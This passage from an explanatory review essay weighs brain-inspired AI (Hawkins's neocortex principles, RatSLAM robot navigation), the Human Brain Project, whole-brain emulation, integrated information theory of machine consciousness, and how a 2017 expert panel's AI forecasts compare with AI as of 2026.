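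John Ngai, who directs the NIH BRAIN Initiative, was more favorable. In *From the BRAIN Director*, he wrote that the answer to whether AI could improve by learning how the brain learns was now "closer to 'yes,'" though he expected the benefits of the new map to come later. Recordings from other animals may prove more useful sooner. Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) reported that researchers had used macaque data to shrink a vision model to a tiny fraction of its original size. IARPA funded MICrONS to advance AI, but so far the project has done much more for neuroscience than for AI.

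### Hawkins's three requirements

Hawkins was more confident about what to borrow. His article circulates in translation as Tech in Japan's *What smart machines should learn from the neocortex*. He pointed out that the neocortex handles vision, touch and language with circuits that look nearly the same everywhere. He concluded that evolution had found a single general algorithm, and he named three features that he thought every intelligent machine would need.

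The first was learning by rewiring. A neuron receives signals on many thin branches, and Hawkins said that 15 to 20 active synapses on one branch are enough for it to recognize a pattern. One neuron can therefore recognize hundreds of patterns. When it learns another, it grows new synapses on one branch and leaves the other branches mostly unchanged. Hawkins thought this was why people can keep learning without forgetting what they already know. An ordinary deep network stores everything in the same weights, so training it on something new can damage what it learned before.

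Hawkins also wanted machines to use sparse distributed representations, in which only a few of many neurons are active at any time. In his example, 100 active neurons out of 10,000 stand for a cat, and each represents something about cats, such as being furry or having claws. If ten of them fail, the other 90 still identify the cat. Two unrelated patterns of this size would share only about one active neuron by chance, so a larger overlap is a sign that two things are alike. The brain can also keep several possibilities open by activating their patterns together. Three unrelated patterns would occupy about 300 neurons, and a fourth would share only about three neurons with them, so there is little risk of mistaking it for one of the three.

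The last requirement was learning through movement. A person who has never seen a stapler turns it over, feels it and presses it, and learns how each movement changes what they see and feel. Hawkins compared the result to a designer's three-dimensional computer model, which can show an object from any side. Numenta had recently concluded that every region of the neocortex combines movement with sensation in this way. Hawkins allowed that a program could learn this way without a body, by following links to "move" through the web.

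He wrote that the AI of 2017 could label images and recognize speech but couldn't reason, plan or act creatively. AI systems in 2026 do all three. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they solve open problems in mathematics. Companies publish few details of their best models, but most large language models whose designs are public are transformers, deep networks that split text into fragments and calculate how much each fragment should draw on the others. Zador, Church's partner on the barcodes, discussed transformers in an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*. He called them "almost a counter-example" to the idea that AI advances by learning from neuroscience, because they look so little like anything he expects to find in a brain.

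These models don't learn by rewiring. Developers usually fix the weights before release, and the model then gets new information mainly from the text it is given. Hawkins identified a real weakness, since a model that could keep learning after release would be very useful. But this weakness hasn't prevented the models from reasoning or planning.

The evidence on sparse representations is more mixed. Many recent models use only a few of their blocks of weights for each fragment of text, much as the brain uses only a few of its neurons at a time, but models that don't do this also work. Deep networks also represent related things by similar lists of numbers, which gives them much of the benefit of overlap even when most of the numbers aren't zero.

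Learning through movement is harder to judge because Hawkins defined it so broadly. Language models first learn from text that people wrote, which involves no movement. Developers then train many of them by trial and error on computer tasks, and following links would count as movement by his definition. But his opening examples, moving through an unfamiliar room and using a pencil, are physical skills, and success with text and software is little evidence of those.

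Hawkins argued that engineers must use the brain's principles because the brain is the only example of intelligence. But one example can show only that its features are enough for intelligence, not which of them are necessary. Hawkins had a good answer to the familiar objection that airplanes don't flap their wings. He pointed out that the Wright brothers studied how birds get lift and steer, and took their propeller and engine from elsewhere. The Wrights, however, could test a wing in a wind tunnel, and Hawkins had no similar way to find out which features of the cortex a machine could do without.

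Hawkins developed his theory in a 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, proposing that thousands of small columns of cortex each learn their own models of objects and settle what they are perceiving by a kind of vote. He also argued that a machine's intelligence depends on how it learns and stores knowledge, not on how well it performs particular tasks. This argument can serve as a reply to the success of language models, but it makes his requirements for intelligence true more or less by definition. In 2024 Numenta launched the Thousand Brains Project, which builds open-source software that learns about objects by moving sensors over them. The project is a better test of his ideas because people can compare its software with other systems.

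Others besides Hawkins want AI to borrow more from the brain. Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* quoted the Harvard neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan as saying that AI needs insights from neuroscience to truly improve. It also described Liquid AI, a company whose designs are inspired by a worm. Earlier borrowing helped, since the networks that transformed image recognition in the 2010s got their layout partly from studies of the cat's visual cortex. So AI can benefit from studying brains, even though capable AI doesn't need Hawkins's three ideas.

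### A rat's map of a suburb

A robot in an unfamiliar place has to build a map while working out where it is on that map. Engineers call this simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. The robot can estimate its position by adding up its movements, but small errors accumulate until the estimate is useless. It needs to correct the estimate by recognizing places it has visited before.

Rats manage this easily. Some of their neurons, called place cells, fire when the rat is in a particular spot, and others fire when its head points in a particular direction. The Australian roboticists Michael Milford and Gordon Wyeth based a navigation system called RatSLAM on these findings. Milford told Balinski (2019), in *Meet the engineer using rats to teach robots*, that copying the two kinds of cell wasn't enough because the neural models couldn't cope with a robot's noisy sensors. The team invented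 a "pose cell" that represents position and direction together, and published it in 2004. A year later, neuroscientists reported discovering grid cells in rats, which turned out to behave rather like pose cells.

Milford and Wyeth (2008) explained in *Mapping a Suburb With a Single Camera* that the pose cells form a three-dimensional block, with two dimensions for position and one for direction. Each cell excites its neighbors and inhibits other cells, so the activity settles into a single cluster, which is the robot's current estimate of where it is. When the robot moves, the software moves the cluster by the same amount.

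Meanwhile the system stores camera views and links each one to the pose cells active at the time. When a familiar view returns, the system adds activity at the linked position. One view isn't enough to move the estimate, because different streets can look alike. One stored view matched 43 places in the suburb. But if several familiar views in a row support the same position, a second cluster grows there and suppresses the first. In one case this took about four seconds.

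The system also keeps a map of remembered places, joined by links that record the distance and direction traveled between them. When the robot recognizes a place after driving around a loop, the links usually don't meet up, so the software adjusts every place on the map:

change in position = 0.5 × sum over links of (position the neighbor implies − current position)

Suppose a link records that two places are 10 meters apart, but the map shows them 14 meters apart. If they have no other links, each moves 2 meters toward the other and the error disappears. A place with several links moves to a position that balances them, and repeated small adjustments spread the error around the loop.

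For the main test, the researchers fixed a MacBook to the roof of a car and drove 66 kilometers through St Lucia, a suburb of Brisbane, in 100 minutes. The laptop's webcam was the only sensor. RatSLAM recognized its return to known roads on more than 51 loops, the longest of them 5 kilometers, and never joined the map wrongly by mistaking a new place for an old one. On the longest loop, the accumulated error had reached 1,200 meters. The best camera-only outdoor result that Milford and Wyeth cited was a 250-meter loop. Wyeth recalled that people at a conference suspected "there must be some trick".

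The map had the right connections but not accurate distances, and severe glare led the system to map one stretch of road twice. The researchers also tuned an important setting, how closely two views must match, on the hardest stretch of the same drive. The car covered each road in only one direction, on one fine day. These limits make the test less general than it sounds, but the result was still impressive for a cheap camera.

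It is unclear how much the system's success owes to rat biology, because Milford and Wyeth wanted the best map rather than the most realistic model of a brain. They moved the cluster of activity by copying it, which is faster than the neural mechanism, and their vision system had "no biological inspiration". They did keep the idea of a single estimate that changes only when a series of familiar views supports the change, and that idea worked well.

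By the time of Kumagai's article, Milford had a practical use in mind, locating vehicles in underground mines, where GPS doesn't work and dust and poor light make navigation hard. According to *Automation-enabling positioning for underground mining*, from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), a project with the equipment maker Caterpillar and the research organization Mining3 began in March 2017. The partners wanted a camera system accurate to within a meter and a second, multi-sensor system accurate to centimeters. In December, QUT (2017) announced that cameras and "biologically-inspired algorithms" could locate vehicles to within meters. A year later the team was preparing its fourth major field trip, and Milford told Mining Monthly, in *Australian research leading underground automation*, that he looked forward to handing the technology to Caterpillar for commercial use.

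By then the technology was very different from a model of rat navigation. Balinski described the project as a trial of RatSLAM but said it combined other methods, including SeqSLAM, which recognizes a place by matching sequences of images and has no pose cells. *What localizes beneath* (2021), by Smith, Boswell, Milford and others, describes a system that added laser scanning and combined the measurements in a particle filter. RatSLAM had been an alternative to this standard technique, which tracks many possible positions and their probabilities. In tests in two working mines, the system's average errors were 0.68 and 1.32 meters, at least 86 percent lower than those of earlier research systems but still far from centimeter accuracy. Caterpillar does not seem to have announced a product based on the work.

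## Whole-brain emulation, machine consciousness and the forecasts

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project to build a supercomputer simulation of the human brain. According to Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures*, it became the ten-year, billion-euro Human Brain Project in 2013, with support from the European Commission. Markram said the project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain down to its cells within a decade, but many neuroscientists didn't believe him.

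### The Human Brain Project

By the time Megan Scudellari wrote about the Human Brain Project for the special report, its emphasis had moved from simulation to "informatics", meaning organizing brain data so that scientists can search it. BINUS University's *The Human Brain Project Reboots* reposts the opening of her article, which begins at a research center in Jülich, Germany. Researchers there were about to freeze a human brain, cut it into several thousand slices and use polarized light to measure which way the nerve fibers run. They hoped scientists would one day explore a brain as they explore a website. The slices would be 60 micrometers thick, 2,000 times as thick as those the Harvard team planned to cut for MICrONS. Such images show the direction of fibers but not which neurons connect to each other, so they can't supply the wiring for a simulation.

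Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes the revolt that preceded the change of direction. In 2014 the project's three-person executive committee, which included Markram, cut much of the project's research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter urging the European Commission to reconsider the project's purpose. Independent specialists then advised the project to state its goals more clearly and restore the lost research, and in February 2015 its board voted to disband the committee. By that June, the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) was describing the aim as an information hub with tools for neuroscientists. The "reboot" Scudellari described had therefore begun about two years before Spectrum reported it.

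The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American. Its scientists had mapped about 200 brain structures in three dimensions and identified six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. They had also built a detailed map, with about 5 million neurons, of part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. A French trial with 356 participants was testing whether models of individual patients' brains could help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said he saw "bits of the brain" in its work rather than the brain itself.

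The European Commission's expert panel judged the project much more favorably. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024) describes the project's objective as a digital infrastructure for collecting, sharing and modeling brain data. By that standard the project did well. Its platform, EBRAINS, had about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions. But Markram had promised something different, and his promise may have helped the project get funded. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Nordmann had complained about immodest funding schemes of this sort in the 2008 issue.

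### Emulation in 2025

The best recent survey of the field is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues. They call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it didn't.

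The fruit fly is among the most advanced cases. Researchers have built whole-brain models from the wiring of the adult fly's brain, and these have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the survey, led the team that built the best known of these models, using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Such neurons are too simple to meet the survey's minimum standard for an emulation, which also requires chemical signaling and connections that grow and disappear. The survey rated existing models of all species on ten dimensions, and none scored well on all of them.

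The work has hardly begun for mammals. The largest human sample mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimeter, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the roughly 100 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $10 trillion, and mammals' neurons are harder to trace than a fish's.

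Processing speed, the focus of many singularity calculations in 2008, is no longer the main obstacle to brain emulation. By the survey's estimate, a single modern graphics chip is fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse brain, though it has too little memory. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections. Researchers would like to measure the activity directly, but they have not yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, they have recorded only about half.

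### Whether a copy would be conscious

A perfect brain emulation might still have no experiences. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about this problem in both issues, and took a firmer position on ordinary computers in the second.

Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, argued that they can. They began with what consciousness doesn't require. Dreamers are conscious while almost cut off from their surroundings. A patient known as H.M. could form no new long-term memories after brain surgery but was plainly conscious. Other patients lose language, or most of their emotions, and still have experiences. Koch and Tononi concluded that a conscious machine wouldn't need any of these abilities either. It would need integrated information, which Tononi's integrated information theory measures with a quantity called phi (Φ).

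Roughly, phi is the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. Take two units, A and B, each either on or off, so that the pair has four possible states. Suppose that each unit repeats its own last state. The present state of the pair then reveals which of the four states came before, which is 2 bits of information. But A alone reveals A's past and B alone reveals B's, 1 bit each, so nothing is left over:

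Φ = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0

Now connect the units so that each copies the other's last state. The pair still reveals its whole past. A alone reveals nothing about A's own past, because its state came from B, and the same is true of B:

Φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

A camera chip with a million on-off sensors is like the first pair. It has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but its phi is zero because each sensor works independently. For larger systems, calculating phi requires finding the division into parts that loses the least information. There are about 4 × 10^90 ways to split the worm's 302 neurons into two groups, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In a sidebar that *The Singularity* reprints in shortened form, Tononi acknowledged that phi could be measured only for very simple systems.

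In 2008 Koch and Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking what is going on. They used a film still of a liquor-store robbery as an example. A conscious machine should see that one man has his hands up because the other is pointing a gun at him, and it shouldn't raise the alarm over a five-year-old with a toy pistol. No program at the time came close to passing. Current AI models, which run on conventional chips, can often explain such a scene correctly.

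Passing the test would no longer persuade Koch and Tononi, who invented it, that a machine was conscious. In 2008 Koch thought that ordinary computers would probably be enough to reproduce consciousness. In 2011, in *Scientific American*'s "A Test for Consciousness", he and Tononi still wrote that a computer could reach high phi if the connections among its transistors and memory elements were complex enough. But in "Consciousness", Tononi and Koch (2014) held that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. The 2011 and 2014 statements are compatible because the first is about a computer's wiring and the second is about its software.

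The special report's article, "Can We Quantify Machine Consciousness?", came three years later. According to the Engineering Ethics Blog, which discussed the article along with encyclopedia entries on the theory, Tononi flatly denied that AI on a standard stored-program computer could be conscious, however convincingly it behaved as if it were. This would also rule out consciousness in a brain simulated on such a computer. Koch and Tononi answered "yes" only for neuromorphic machines. If such a machine were highly conscious, they wrote, it would have a right to its own life, and "society would have to learn to share the world with its own creations."

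The distinction follows from the theory's requirement of physical integration, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* contrasts with merely functional integration. In a simulation, one model neuron affects another only because a processor reads one number and updates another. The processor's circuits are the same whether it simulates a brain or adds up a spreadsheet. On a chip such as BrainScaleS, the neurons' circuits act on one another directly, so the chip could in principle have a much higher phi.

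On this view, an uploaded mind on a conventional computer could have a person's memories and mannerisms, and beg not to be switched off, without being conscious. Koch answered no when GeekWire took up the question of uploading in 2019. Most AI researchers would probably disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) calls computational functionalism the dominant view in the field. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of, so a sufficiently faithful copy would be conscious.

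The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theory also implies consciousness where there is no reason to suspect any. He imagined a machine that multiplies a long list of numbers by a Vandermonde matrix, a table in which each row contains the powers of one number (1, x, x², x³ and so on). Every output depends on every input, so splitting the machine up loses much information. A large enough version could have a higher phi than a brain, even though it only does one fixed calculation.

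Tononi replied that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went around the Earth. Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, agreed that facts should outrank intuitions but asked what the observable facts about consciousness are. His answer is strong because astronomers could check Copernicus's model against the positions of the planets, but nobody can check whether the matrix machine feels anything.

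Researchers can at least test integrated information theory on people. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment in Nature that supporters of the theory and of a rival had designed together. The team recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at images for different lengths of time. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw an image. Some activity there lasted as long as the image, but the team did not find the lasting synchronization. Some of the rival theory's predictions also failed. Nobody measured phi itself, so the result counts against the theory's account of the brain but does not settle anything about machines.

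### The panel's forecasts

IEEE Spectrum asked its panel when computers would be as capable as the brain, and whether they had qualms about machines with human-level intelligence or more. Their answers were:

| Panelist | When | Qualms |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson, economist | Within a century or so with brain emulation, two to four centuries without | Yes; a change as big as the arrival of farming or industry |
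| Martine Rothblatt, founder of the transhumanist Terasem Movement | In the 21st century | None; people will select friendly machines |
| Ruchir Puri, IBM Watson | No date; "a while" | No answer printed |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | By 2029 | Some peril, as with every technology; people should merge with AI |
| Carver Mead, Caltech | No date | None; technology has done far more good than harm |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Possibly within a few decades, with great uncertainty | Keeping control of AI as it becomes more intelligent |
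| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Well over 100 years | None; it is too far off to imagine |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | 20 to 50 years for reading and reasoning as fluently as people | Machines with too much power, more than machines that are too smart |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | "Soon" | No answer printed |

Spectrum's list also includes Markram, but Futurism's *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017) counted only nine contributors. Brooks had changed the question to ask about machines "as intelligent and as conscious as humans", then added a second forecast of 50 to 100 years for machines that match dogs. Futurism mistakenly reported the forecast for dogs as his answer for humans. It also placed Hanson's forecast within the 21st century and dropped his condition about emulation. The article ended by claiming that nobody disputed that the singularity was close, although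 Brooks did.

Hanson's condition goes back to *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He thought the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to stop trying to understand the mind and "simply focus on copying the brain". Engineers would scan a brain, model how each part of each neuron turns inputs into outputs, and run the result. He expected good enough scanners and computers within a few decades, but thought the models of neuron parts might take longer. He saw no reason why the parts not yet modeled should be harder to model than the rest, and he cited Markram's Blue Brain as impressive progress.

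Hanson was more interested in what would happen next. By his estimates, the human population doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 900 years once they farmed, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each change sped up growth between 60 and 250 times. He argued that another such change would come from something that relieved the shortage of human labor, and that copies of one well-trained mind would do that cheaply. He wrote that the economy would then take between a week and a month to double. Dividing 15 years by his own multipliers gives about three weeks to three months. His 2017 estimate, "perhaps" every month, falls within that range.

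In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), the journalist Timothy B. Lee saw no reason to think that anyone could ever scan a human brain and produce a working equivalent in software. "Ever" is too strong, given what the fly models can already do. But Hanson was too optimistic about the neuron models, because working out a neuron's function from its structure was still one of the field's main unsolved problems seventeen years after his article.

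Rothblatt made the boldest claim about emulation in the special report. She expected that people would no longer die, because computerized versions of them would "insist they are still alive". Such insistence is poor evidence of survival, since a language model trained on someone's diary might generate the same claim.

Spectrum printed both claims in the survey without comment, as it did Kurzweil's. The survey included none of the doubts about uploading that Zorpette had put at the front of the 2008 issue. The special report's articles were more skeptical. Scudellari described how the largest attempt to simulate a human brain had given way to a search tool, and under Koch and Tononi's theory, a copy on an ordinary computer would have no inner life. Hasler's claim that existing technology was enough was about hardware, not about copying a particular person.

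Nine years later, the panel's long-range forecasts look the least accurate. Hanson expected progress without emulation to take at least two centuries, but AI has already made most of that progress without it, while researchers can barely emulate a fly's brain. Marcus's earliest date for fluent reading and reasoning was 2037, but AI systems already do both well enough to complete long software tasks and solve open problems in mathematics. He had expected this to need techniques "perhaps fairly different" from those of 2017. Google researchers published the transformer in June of that year, a new architecture but still a form of deep learning.

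Kurzweil's 2029, the earliest date on the panel, no longer looks eccentric. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Others think it will take longer. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also from November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 percent chance that runaway progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even 2040 is only 23 years after the special report, near the early end of Marcus's range and far earlier than Brooks's.

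Brooks's forecast of a century already looks much too long for intelligence alone, but he can still say that he asked about robots and consciousness. Robots remain well behind people at many physical tasks, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

Bostrom's answer has held up best. He thought human-level AI within a few decades was credible, but stressed that it could come sooner or later. His main worry was scalable control, his term for engineering an AI so that it keeps doing what people intend however intelligent it becomes. Developers still don't know how to guarantee this.
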